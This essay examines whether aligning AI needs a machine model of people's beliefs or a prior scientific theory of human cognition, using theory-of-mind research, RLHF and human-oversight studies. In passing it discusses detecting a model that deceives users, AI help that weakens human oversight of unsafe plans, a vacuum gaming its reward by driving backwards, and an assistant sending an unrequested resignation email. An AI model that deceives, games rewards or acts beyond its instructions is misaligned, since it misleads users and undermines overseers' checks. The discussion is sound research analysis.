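# Whether aligned AI needs a model of people's minds, or its makers need a science of them

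## The two claims and the words they use

The sentence "we must understand human minds before we can align AI" is common in writing about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in keeping with people's intentions and values. It can mean that the AI system must have some model of what the people around it believe, or that scientists must find out how human thinking works before engineers can build a system that behaves well.

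An example shows the difference between the two claims. A woman tells her software assistant to "clear my calendar" for the afternoon. She believes a client has called off the three o'clock meeting, but she misread an email about a different week. If the assistant deletes every entry and sends out cancellations, it does exactly what she said, and she loses the meeting. To do better, it might have to recognize that she thinks the meeting is off, compare this with her inbox, and ask her. Those requirements concern what the assistant contains. Whether its engineers first had to know why people misread emails, or how long people hold a mistaken belief despite contrary evidence, is a separate question.

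The *machine claim* is that an AI system must itself contain a model of people's beliefs to be aligned. The *science claim* is that researchers must understand human cognition scientifically before they can align AI. Scientific understanding here means an explicit, tested and shareable account of how something works that explains as well as predicts. A *requirement argument* is an argument that alignment depends on a prior understanding of how people form, update and make sense of their beliefs. Such arguments do not always make clear which claim they support. A 2022 review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, has something close to both. Its abstract calls the ability to infer human mental states a "prerequisite" for bringing AI into society, for example in healthcare and driving. Its introduction recommends that researchers design AI models "heavily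 guided" by data from cognitive science and neuroscience.

### Alignment, reward and human feedback

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, describes aligned systems as ones that "reliably do things that people want them to do". It roughly defines human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, suitably corrected by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. Because of the correction by reflection, an aligned assistant in the calendar example has to go by what the woman would ask for if she learned that the meeting was still on, which differs from what she asked for. A workshop abstract, *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), adds that systems should act consistently with human values even when nobody is monitoring them.

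Much technical work represents what people want as numbers. A *reward function* scores each outcome or action by how good it is for a person. For the woman, a free afternoon might score 5 and a missed client meeting minus 50. Even if those scores are exactly right, they don't explain her instruction. Someone who knew only the scores would expect her to protect the meeting, and would need to know about her false belief to make sense of what she said.

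Hardly anyone could write down a reward function for open-ended conversation, so developers infer one from people's judgements. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt and a human rater marks the better one. From a large number of such comparisons the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer. The usual formula for this step is

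P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model, by trial and error, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

That formula already contains a simple theory of the rater, which is that people usually pick the better answer and make mistakes at random. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts from the worry that these mistakes are not random. Raters have idiosyncratic assumptions, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, which can skew a training signal in a consistent direction. For example, every rater who shared the woman's mistake about the meeting would rate the assistant that deleted it as the better one.

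### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from primate research. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (1978), Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah four short videos of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas. After each video she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks off a box.

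They thought Sarah credited the actor with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it, but granted that this experiment alone could not exclude other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They call this second possibility empathy. It still involves reading the actor's purpose, but not inferring what the actor knows. An assistant built that way would grasp that the woman wants a free afternoon, and would delete the meeting. It would not satisfy the machine claim, which is about beliefs.

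The word "theory" makes the two claims easy to confuse. Premack and Woodruff used it because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Neither reason concerns published and tested accounts of the mind. Premack and Woodruff also set aside whether the chimpanzee's inferences were accurate or complete, which they considered too difficult to test at the time. An AI system could therefore need a theory of mind in their sense without anybody needing a scientific theory of the mind.

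The usual test for reasoning about beliefs is the *false-belief test*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. The best-known version has two characters, Sally and Anne.

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Younger children tend to say the box, where the marble really is. The test only works if the belief is false, because if Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly just by knowing where it was. Children begin to understand false beliefs at three or four, and, according to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, the ability becomes fully stable at five or six.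 The calendar request poses the same kind of problem, since the meeting is not where the woman thinks it is. Researchers have also given such tests to language models, but disagree about what the results mean.

### Two senses of "implicit"

To answer the Sally question, a child needs an idea of belief, but she must also follow a story, understand the question and hold back what she herself knows. Psychologists therefore looked for tests without words. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, measured how long infants looked at an actor who searched for an object. The infants looked longer when the search did not match the actor's belief, as though surprised. Other laboratories recorded where children looked just before an actor moved. In developmental psychology, *implicit* theory of mind means this sort of belief tracking, which shows in a child's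 gaze years before the child can answer the Sally question.

It is unclear how solid the finding is. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports an attempt to repeat four influential tasks of the second type, which record anticipatory looks, using the original stimuli and procedures. Only one of the four replicated reliably, and that one failed too once the researchers had removed confounds. Results on the different tasks did not correlate, as would be expected if they all measured the same ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint without peer review, reports a simpler test, run across many laboratories, of whether people's looks distinguish an actor who knows something from one who does not. The looks of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers did not, and the study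 did not test false beliefs. Attempts to repeat the surprise experiments with infants have had mixed results.

Even with better replications, it would be unclear how to interpret the results. As *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains, an infant might be using a rule of behaviour, such as "people go to where they last saw something". Or the infant might "register" what another person has seen without representing a belief.

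In machine learning, by contrast, an *implicit model* is one that a system uses but nobody wrote down. It was produced by training and is stored in the network's weights, and the system may be unable to state it. From here on, this report uses "implicit" only in this sense, and the trouble with infants' gaze has no bearing on it. A language model that answers the Sally question in words has done what psychologists call an explicit task, but whatever it used to answer is implicit because no programmer wrote it.

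### A formal definition from 2026

The computer scientist Fabio Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers what he presents as the first rigorous definition of theory of mind for machines. Let A be the set of possible agents, E the set of possible environments, M a space of models and O a space of what he calls insights. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

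f : A × E → M, with f(a, e) = m

where each model m is itself a mapping

m : E → O, with m(e) = o.

The mapping f takes a person in a setting and returns a model of that person, m. The model takes a situation and returns insights about the person, such as her intention, her emotional state or her most likely next decision. In the calendar example, f would take the woman at her work and return a model of her. Given this afternoon's request and inbox, that model would return "believes that the client has cancelled". In a second version of the definition, f depends only on the agent, or on a class of agents, and the setting enters later, through m. The assistant could start with a model of office workers and narrow it to her. Both f and m change over time as evidence comes in.

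Cuzzolin bases the definition on eight principles drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI. The system should keep learning as long as it runs, both by watching and by interacting. When it has no evidence about someone, it should use its own thinking as a stand-in for theirs, and combine this simulation with hypotheses that it checks. When the evidence is ambiguous, it should seek more, which the assistant would do by asking. The remaining principles cover beliefs about other people's beliefs, the need for many kinds of output, and uncertainty about states nobody can observe.

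The definition puts no condition on where f comes from. A programmer could write parts of it by hand, or training could produce all of it, in which case perhaps no person would understand it. But the definition is too broad for the machine claim, which requires the model to include what the person believes. A prediction of behaviour counts as an insight, so a system that only forecast the woman's next click would satisfy the definition without representing any of her beliefs. Cuzzolin himself wants more than this, arguing that machines should be able to explain why people act as they do.

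### Where the claims differ

The two claims differ on who has the model of people's minds. Under the machine claim, the assistant has it, while under the science claim, it belongs to a community of researchers who keep it in papers and textbooks. The assistant's model may be implicit, even a jumble of learned associations, as long as it represents the right beliefs. The researchers' account has to be explicit and explain how people's minds work.

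They also differ over when someone needs the model. The assistant needs it when it interprets the request, and could have acquired it in training or from an email ten minutes earlier. The researchers need theirs before they can do alignment work, possibly years before the assistant exists. The two models also have to be accurate about different things. The assistant has to know one woman's belief about one meeting accurately enough to choose the right action, but it can be quite wrong about why she holds that belief. A scientific account has to be right about people in general. A psychologist might know precisely how often office workers misread emails without knowing that this woman has just misread one.

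### Three strengths of the science claim

People who say that alignment needs a science of the mind differ on how much science it needs. The strong version of the science claim is that a complete theory of human cognition has to come first. Few people put it that baldly, but the forum post *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety* comes fairly close. It argues that nobody understands human values well enough to define them formally and program them into an AI, and that only a research programme centred on psychology can change that. A complete theory is likely to take a long time. Even Cuzzolin, who is sympathetic to borrowing from the sciences of the mind, judges that neuroscience cannot yet do much to guide the design of a machine theory of mind.

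The middle version is that researchers need to know enough about human error to correct known faults in human feedback. UK AISI's agenda fits this version because it aims to design evaluation methods that reduce the effect of raters' biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* more or less fits it too. In that paper, Irving and Askell argue that nobody can train AI to do what people want without studying people. They say proper alignment will require resolving many uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias, which only experiments can do. Their programme is demanding, but it is a list of questions to answer rather than a finished theory.

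In the weak version, research on people runs alongside alignment work and each informs the other. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the company's announcement of the same paper, fits this version. It discusses starting collaborations between machine learning and social science, and hiring social scientists to work on the problem full time. The weak version drops the word "before". Alignment may still need such research to succeed, but the research doesn't have to be finished first.

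Evidence for one version does not automatically support a stronger one. Evidence that raters err systematically supports the middle version but gives little support to the strong version, because people can correct a systematic error without a theory of its cause, as when a shopkeeper subtracts two kilos from the reading of a scale that always reads two kilos too high.

### Necessary and sufficient

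Both claims are about necessary conditions. A condition is *necessary* for alignment if alignment cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees alignment. Neither claim requires a model of people's beliefs to be sufficient, and it is not, since a con artist can have an excellent model of what his victim believes and use it to cheat him.

Necessary and sufficient conditions are easy to confuse when an argument starts from the failure of an existing method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that direct training on human feedback is "not sufficient" for research tasks that people find hard to check, because human approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks. It does not follow that feedback is unnecessary or that a science of the mind is necessary. The paper names two other approaches that might fill the gap. Developers could train systems on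 tasks that are easier to check and rely on the behaviour carrying over, or they could improve the reward signal, for instance by breaking a hard task into parts.

A single aligned system that lacks the supposed requirement is enough to refute a claim of necessity. The calendar example shows this on a small scale. If the assistant has a fixed rule to ask before it cancels any meeting that involves other people, it handles the woman's request correctly without a model of her beliefs. A defender of the machine claim can reply that this is only one request, and that nobody could write enough such rules to cover everything a user might be wrong about.

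## Arguments for a requirement, and which claim each one needs

People who think alignment depends on understanding minds argue from at least five starting points: the ambiguity of instructions, the errors of human raters, the difficulty of defining deception, the human brain as an example of a fairly safe mind, and the need for people and machines to share concepts. They rarely number their premises, so the lists below are reconstructions. Each list labels the step where the argument moves from a need for some model of people to a need for researchers to understand people first.

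Some of the arguments also rely on the claim that an AI system must itself think as people do, which differs from the machine claim. A doctor can know that her patient believes antibiotics cure colds, and choose her words accordingly, without believing it herself. And a machine that thought just like an office worker might not know what a particular office worker believes about her three o'clock meeting.

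### Ambiguous instructions

The most familiar argument starts from requests like the one about the calendar.

1. People often give instructions that are ambiguous or mistaken.
2. An aligned system does what they mean, even when they say something else.
3. To do so it has to infer what they intend, and for that it needs a model of their minds.
4. *Step to the science claim:* nobody can build such a model without a scientific theory of the mind.

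The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell moves from similar examples to a similar conclusion in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* One of her examples is a Roomba vacuum whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards. Mitchell concludes that solving the alignment problem will require "a broad, scientifically based theory of intelligence".

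Ambiguity alone doesn't support Mitchell's conclusion. She makes a separate argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On that view, developers could insert a goal into an intelligent system from outside. Mitchell objects that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this. In people, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a culture, so a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through an upbringing of its own. She argues that researchers cannot even define the alignment problem until they know how separable intelligence is from these things.

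Even if she is right about the upbringing, a theory need not come first, since parents bring up children without one. She also asks for a theory of intelligence in general, which might explain little about how office workers come to believe false things about their meetings. And her column opens with an example that seems to count against step 4. Years ago she used a computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When something she typed produced an error, she could enter DWIM and the computer would try to work out what she had meant. It succeeded surprisingly often, though its programmers had no scientific theory of intelligence to put into it.

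Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, stays closer to steps 1 to 3. He reasons that a system that doesn't grasp that people have thoughts can hardly grasp that they have values. He infers that the models of the time probably could not read mental states, because they did badly at games and social tasks and could be tricked by prompts designed for that purpose. He proposes developing theory of mind in five stages, from control of movement to empathy and an understanding that others have their own beliefs. He takes the stages from neuroscience, evolutionary biology and child development, and he gives a large role to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action. But he calls this inspiration, and he proposes a design even though he grants that little is known about how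 mirror neurons develop in infants, so in practice he relies on the weak version of the science claim.

His proposal also depends on likeness between machine and person. Once the system can infer what others want, Hewson would train it to be kind, which he defines as choosing the action a that maximises

Σ over people i of E[ Σ over times k ≥ t of γ^(k−t) R_i(k) ]

where R_i(k) is the reward to person i at time k and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. In words, the system maximises the expected future reward of everyone it knows. It cannot observe anyone's reward function, so Hewson assumes that other people's reward functions resemble its own and has it estimate their wants from what they have in common with it. That assumption is a large one. A calendar assistant with no use for free afternoons would badly misjudge how much the woman wants hers.

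Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, treats theory of mind as an opportunity rather than a requirement. Someone who types "Help me file my tax return" may want to find an adviser, complete the form or learn how filing works, and a model that infers which will give better help. But it can also infer wrongly. It might take a user's complaints about the boss as a wish to resign, and send a resignation email. Street adds that there may be accurate inferences the system should not act on, for instance if the user wants to harm somebody. The research she calls for at this point is mostly about the machines, to find out whether language models already adjust their answers to what they infer about users. This is compatible with the machine claim but doesn't support the science claim.

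LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires something different, communication in language. Language lets people state a goal as specifically as they like, whereas an objective function fixes a crude proxy for the goal in advance. He offers children as a proof of concept. People have always produced new agents of human-level intelligence whose values may differ from theirs and over whom they have limited control, and they align most of them by talking to them.

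This may not avoid the machine claim. An assistant that can ask "Do you want me to cancel the client as well?" has less to guess, but it must still understand the reply. LaCroix also cites evidence that language and theory of mind support each other's development in children, so a system with enough language may end up with a model of beliefs anyway. His example counts against step 4, because parents manage without cognitive science. It is only partial evidence, though. He points out that children are born with a capacity for language, and upbringing might work much less well on a mind that lacked the rest of what they inherit.

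One can also reject premise 2. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone concerned negotiate those standards. On this view, the calendar assistant is aligned if it does what a good assistant should, and asking before it cancels could be one of the standards. This weakens the link between alignment and reading one user's mind, but I doubt it removes it, because the people negotiating would probably want a standard about noticing when the boss has got something wrong.

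### Flawed supervision

Irving and Askell's argument from 2019 concerns the people who train and check AI systems.

1. Developers rely on human judgement to align AI systems.
2. Human judgement has systematic errors and limits.
3. Training passes the errors on to the system, and they become harder to notice as systems outgrow their supervisors' expertise.
4. Developers therefore have to make human supervision more reliable.
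5. *Step to the science claim:* they can do that only with research on how people judge.

This argument does not need the machine claim, because raters' mistakes would spoil a system's training whether or not the system modeled the raters' beliefs.

Irving is also a co-author of a newer version, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, which UK AISI published in 2026. They argue that human judgements matter at every stage, from choosing the training data to overseeing systems at work, and that researchers have hardly examined the psychology of these judgements. They name five bottlenecks, to which the examples here are additions:

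- biased and context-sensitive judgement, as when a mediocre answer gets a high rating because the one next to it is terrible
- plural and contested values, as when two raters disagree because they want different things from an assistant
- limited attention and throughput, as when an auditor has to find one bad action among thousands of harmless ones
- limited counterfactual reasoning, as when a rater must judge what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise
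- expertise-limited verification, as when a rater can't tell from reading a program whether it will run.

These bottlenecks differ in how much cognitive science they call for. A company can increase throughput by hiring more raters. Where people disagree about values, experiments can measure the disagreement but cannot settle whose values should prevail. Step 5 is most plausible for biased judgement, because somebody has to find a bias before anyone can correct it. Voudouris and colleagues themselves write that the cognitive and social sciences "have a major part to play", which is a weaker claim than that they are necessary.

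Several of the same people proposed a half-day workshop, *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. In what they call a "call to arms", they ask what the target of alignment is, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how contact with AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. On the last question, they list distortions that psychologists have documented over decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they have found something good enough. The proposers assert that these distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial systems. They also admit that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text. Those are the ratings that matter most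 here, and for them premise 2 is partly an extrapolation from other tasks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) has more direct evidence, from questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, one of the two AI models tested, was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all the questions the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78%.

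Shi and colleagues then tried to help the raters. In one condition, Sonnet supplied three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second condition, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Accuracy fell similarly on the questions Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters were more accurate than before where the model was right, but less accurate where it needed correcting. With both kinds of help, they also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans. The researchers caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not prove that the help caused the change.

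I take this as good support for premises 2 and 4, because developers who gave their raters an AI assistant and looked only at overall accuracy could lose much of the value of human oversight without noticing. It gives step 5 limited support. Two of the remedies that Shi and colleagues suggest come from behavioural research: showing raters evidence without the model's verdict, and asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. But the researchers found the problem by measuring raters on the task itself, without a theory of why people defer to machines.

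Developers could try to avoid the problem by breaking a hard question into easier ones, but this engineering alternative also depends on an unanswered question about human judgement. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, current methods for doing this assume that one person can judge each part correctly. In alignment research, some parts would be questions on which experts disagree, such as how much people can learn from a certain experiment about whether a new model is scheming. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is so.

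I think the supervision argument is the best of the five for the science claim, and it supports the middle version. Developers need to know where raters make mistakes on the tasks they are given and what reduces those mistakes, which doesn't require a complete theory of cognition.

### What counts as deception

Milan Cvitkovic's *neurotechnology is critical for ai alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has an argument that concerns the minds of machines more than the minds of users. A commenter named Emerson restates it in a reply, and with deception as the example it runs like this:

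1. To align AI models, researchers need to know whether a model is deceiving people.
2. To find out, they need a definition of deception that they can apply to the model's internal workings.
3. The concept comes from human minds, and the best way to validate a definition is to test it in humans.
4. *Step to the science claim:* so they must study deception in humans before they can reliably detect it in machines.

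Emerson is sympathetic but suggests that a behavioural definition might be enough. One such definition of deception is systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. This doesn't require the model to have beliefs or intentions. Researchers could look for whatever happens inside the model when it behaves this way, and change that, without asking whether it resembles what happens in a human liar.

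Emerson's example is a language model that gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly in other contexts. It might be lying in the human sense, asserting what it believes to be false. Or the context might have led it to play a character who gets such questions wrong, in which case it may have no relevant beliefs. A detector validated on human liars would catch the lie but could miss the role-play, even though the user is misinformed either way. The human concept of lying would be too narrow for this purpose. Emerson is unsure how convincing this is, and asks Cvitkovic why human-derived concepts would be essential.

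Cvitkovic's view has some support, because someone who starts from behaviour has to see the bad behaviour before looking for its cause, and successful deception goes unnoticed. A definition in terms of internal workings could in principle help researchers catch a model whose deceptions had so far gone undetected. The behavioural definition also involves some psychology, because it refers to the false beliefs of the person deceived. But researchers can usually establish those by asking the person, which takes no neuroscience.

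The argument's weak point is the move from premise 3 to step 4, because the best way to validate a definition needn't be the only way. Researchers could also train models to deceive in known ways and test whether a detector picks up the deception. So the argument, which doesn't involve the machine claim, supports at most the middle version of the science claim, and only for the few concepts that researchers want to look for inside models.

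### The brain as a blueprint

LaCroix's discussion of children raised the possibility that people are easy to align because of what they inherit. Several researchers want to find out what that is and copy it.

1. Humans are the only agents with general intelligence that we know of, and they often cooperate and behave safely.
2. These traits depend on the structure of the brain and the way it learns.
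3. Developers could make AI safer by building the same mechanisms into it.
4. *Step to the science claim:* to copy the mechanisms, researchers must first find out how they work.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how to align brain-like AI, has proposed working out how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, which might be a source of good motives for such AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys a much wider range of ideas, including detailed simulations of brains, AI systems fine-tuned on recordings of brain activity, attempts to infer the brain's reward functions, and the use of neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks. It describes many of these as embryonic and calls the study of the brain a "promising route" to safety, but doesn't call it a requirement.

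Mineault and colleagues raise the objection that people are not all that safe, citing warfare, prejudice and susceptibility to manipulation. They answer that developers should copy selectively, reproducing the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation and theory of mind, and leaving out the rest.

Copying only some human traits makes the argument depend more on science. Someone might copy a whole brain by scanning and simulating it without understanding much about how it works. Copying compassion without tribalism requires knowing what the parts of the brain do and whether they can be separated. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, makes a similar proposal. It concedes that many of the relevant abilities are poorly understood, including how people simulate other minds in order to cooperate, and concludes that large-scale neuroscience is needed.

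The blueprint argument supports the word "first", since nobody can deliberately copy a mechanism before finding it. But it applies only to developers who have chosen this route, and not to all of them. Fine-tuning a model on brain recordings may transfer something useful that nobody has identified, just as ordinary training produces implicit models. The argument therefore supports a conditional version of the science claim. It also bears somewhat on the machine claim, because theory of mind is among the features worth copying, but a developer could equally well get it by training a model on text.

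*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) objects to the broader aim of making AI act in line with observed human behaviour, because doing so before deployment builds people's biases into the system. The paper adds that such a system may be confined to human perspectives and miss discoveries it could have made outside them. Selective copying is meant to avoid this, but it can work only if the selection is good.

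### Shared concepts and shared reasoning

The last group of arguments is about what people and AI systems need to have in common. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People state their values in terms of concepts, such as "fair" or "pedestrian".
2. An AI system that uses the same words may attach different concepts to them.
3. If it does, it can't share the values that people express with those words.
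4. So people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values.

*Step to the science claim:* to align the concepts, researchers need to know how people acquire and use them.

They support premise 2 with two examples of AI failures. An image classifier learned to label snow "wolf" because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road away from any crosswalk. They attribute her death to the car's lack of a concept of people crossing outside crosswalks. They also cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a rabbit at one moment of its life, and nothing the speaker does will show which. If words don't establish that two humans share a concept,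 a chatbot's fluent English is weak evidence that it means what we mean.

In their most interesting example, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short wide glass and a tall narrow one. A young child believes the tall glass holds more, even after watching the pouring. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so the two may find it hard to agree on a fair division. Many parents solve this by using two identical glasses. They can do so because they have a model of the child's beliefs, which they don't need to share. The example therefore supports the machine claim better than it supports premise 4.

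The standard that Rane and colleagues set also shifts somewhat. Their stated goal is communication with AI that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among people, which a system with very different inner workings might achieve. A page later, they say that performance in language is not enough and require a shared conceptual structure. Only the second standard requires AI to think as people do.

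Rane and colleagues' examples give some support to the word "before" in step 4. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist mean different things by "motion", so they will talk past each other about the aims of physics. But Rane and colleagues also describe humans aligning their concepts during conversation. People who differ over what "democracy" means can still argue about it, and in doing so they clarify both the concept and what they value in it. That would be a reason to work on concepts and values together. On the step to the science claim, Rane and colleagues say that the tools of cognitive science can "accelerate progress", which amounts to the weak version.

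Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, a single-author preprint, comes closest to the plainest form of the requirement argument. He says the alignment problem "contains a prior problem" and that anyone who wants to align AI with people must first ask how people come to treat something they observe as a thing to draw conclusions about. For example, people following the same public controversy may see it as a safety risk, a civil rights question or an economic opportunity. They have the same observations but are trying to estimate different things.

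Takahashi's formal account starts from three quantities. The target Y is what someone is trying to estimate, the representation T is a compressed summary of their observations that keeps roughly everything useful for estimating Y, and the error L measures how far off their predictions were. People can't retain everything, so what they keep depends on what they want to know. A woman checking whether she has a free afternoon and a colleague wondering whether the client is annoyed will remember different things from the same email. Takahashi then defines an *alignment map*, which translates one person's representation into a form another can use, and he describes alignment as "processability, not agreement".

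He thereby rejects the view that AI must think as people do. His ideal system mediates between people who think differently, so it would need a model of how each of them sees the matter, which is a demanding form of the machine claim. The evidence for this claim is thin. The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to future research. It checks its framework against personality typologies related to the Myers-Briggs test, but many psychologists doubt that such typologies are sound. His use of "prior" is also ambiguous. One question can be logically prior to another without anybody having to answer it first. For example, people count correctly for years before they ask what numbers are. Takahashi treats RLHF as a special case of what he describes, and its developers built it without his theory.

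A position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, explicitly defends the view he rejects. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* argues that in many settings, especially high-stakes ones, AI systems should be accurate, reason similarly to their users and report their reasoning faithfully. It calls this *cognitive alignment*. The paper reviews evidence that cognitive alignment makes systems easier to understand and more trustworthy, and presents a new survey in which many users called it "essential" when the reasons behind a judgement or action mattered to them.

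Such a survey measures what users want, which may well decide whether hospitals or courts adopt a system. It can't show that a system that reasons differently would fail to act in keeping with people's values. Faithful reporting may matter most, and similarity may help because people follow familiar reasoning more easily. But a system that reasoned just as its supervisors do would tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to catch. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, human supervisors were useful because their errors differed from the model's. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models.

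This argument does support a need for some science of people's minds, as a way to check the system. A system trained on radiologists' decisions might come to reason like a radiologist without anyone understanding how radiologists think. To confirm that it had, someone would need an account of radiologists' reasoning to compare it with. That is a version of the middle claim, limited to one profession at a time.

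### Whether the research has to come first

Much of the urgency in these writings is about when to start. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends partly on how long a solution will take to prepare. The workshop proposal calls for cognitive scientists to engage "seriously and soon". These are reasons to begin research on people early, and they would apply equally if alignment work continued at the same time. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* also raises the question of how AI changes people's values, which gives a reason not to hold up alignment work until the research is finished. If AI does change those values, a finished account of them could be out of date by the time developers used it.

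UK AISI's agenda lists scientific goals and engineering goals side by side and doesn't require either to be met first. One of its questions is whether to give more weight to judgements that raters are confident about. A developer could test this by comparing a model trained with the extra weighting to one trained without it, even if they didn't know why some raters are overconfident. The comparison would produce knowledge about people, but as a result of alignment work.

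A remedy that nobody understands can fail when conditions change. The Royal Navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice for decades before anyone knew about vitamin C. It then switched to lime juice, which has much less of the vitamin, and scurvy came back on polar expeditions. Similarly, a correction for raters' biases that works on today's answers might fail on longer or more persuasive ones. This is a good reason to look for explanations, but it doesn't show that people should wait for one before using a remedy that works.

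Humans also may not have to do the research. Another commenter on Cvitkovic's post recalls predicting, around 2010, that neuroscientists would have a draft of human-friendly values for AI before anyone got close to building a general AI. The plan was to study brains and behaviour in the ordinary way, work out the procedure people use to make decisions, and use it as a basis for working out what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The commenter calls this a path not taken, and describes newer proposals that would have a very capable AI work out the structure of the human mind instead. If that succeeded, the AI would have the model and no researcher would need to understand it. People would still have to decide whether to trust the result, using the same limited judgement that worries Voudouris and colleagues.

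## Whether either claim follows from the other

The machine claim and the science claim can each seem to imply the other. If an aligned assistant has to contain a model of what people believe, it seems that somebody must find out how people come to believe things before anyone can build one. And if alignment depends on a science of people, one might expect that science to end up inside the machine.

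Neither claim follows from the other without a further premise. The machine claim is that a system is aligned only if it has a model of people's beliefs. The science claim is that a system is aligned only if researchers understand human cognition scientifically. To get from the machine claim to the science claim, one needs a premise such as that no system has the model unless researchers have the science. To go the other way, one needs the premise that researchers have the science only if the system has the model, or at least that the science helps with alignment only by way of a model in the machine. A model without a science would count against the first premise, and a useful science without a machine model would count against the second. The table gives an example of each case, along with examples that have both a model and a science and examples that have neither.

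| | Researchers have a science of the relevant thinking | No science is involved |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent models people's beliefs** | A tutoring program built on research into pupils' mistakes | Ordinary people |
| **The agent does not** | An iron that switches itself off | A system kept away from human topics |

### Ordinary people

Suppose the woman in the calendar example has a human secretary. He has seen the client's email too, and when she tells him to clear her afternoon he says, "You know it's next week they can't do?" He has worked out that she has a false belief and where she got it, though he has never read a psychology book. People were working out each other's beliefs long before the first psychology laboratories opened in the nineteenth century.

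People don't always model each other's minds well, especially those of people unlike themselves. Autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other, and a newcomer to a country may mistake politeness for agreement. But the example only requires that people's models of each other are often good enough to act on and didn't come from a science.

Nobody built the secretary, so he doesn't refute the science claim, which is about AI systems. But he does show that someone can have a model of minds without a science of them. Anyone who infers the science claim from the machine claim therefore has to explain why building a model would require a science when developing one while growing up does not.

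### An iron that switches itself off

Suppose a manufacturer of irons hires human-factors researchers, who study how people use equipment and what mistakes they make. They find that people who leave an iron standing for more than eight minutes have nearly always forgotten about it, and that many of them are sure they turned it off. The engineers add a motion sensor and a timer so that the iron switches off after eight minutes without movement.

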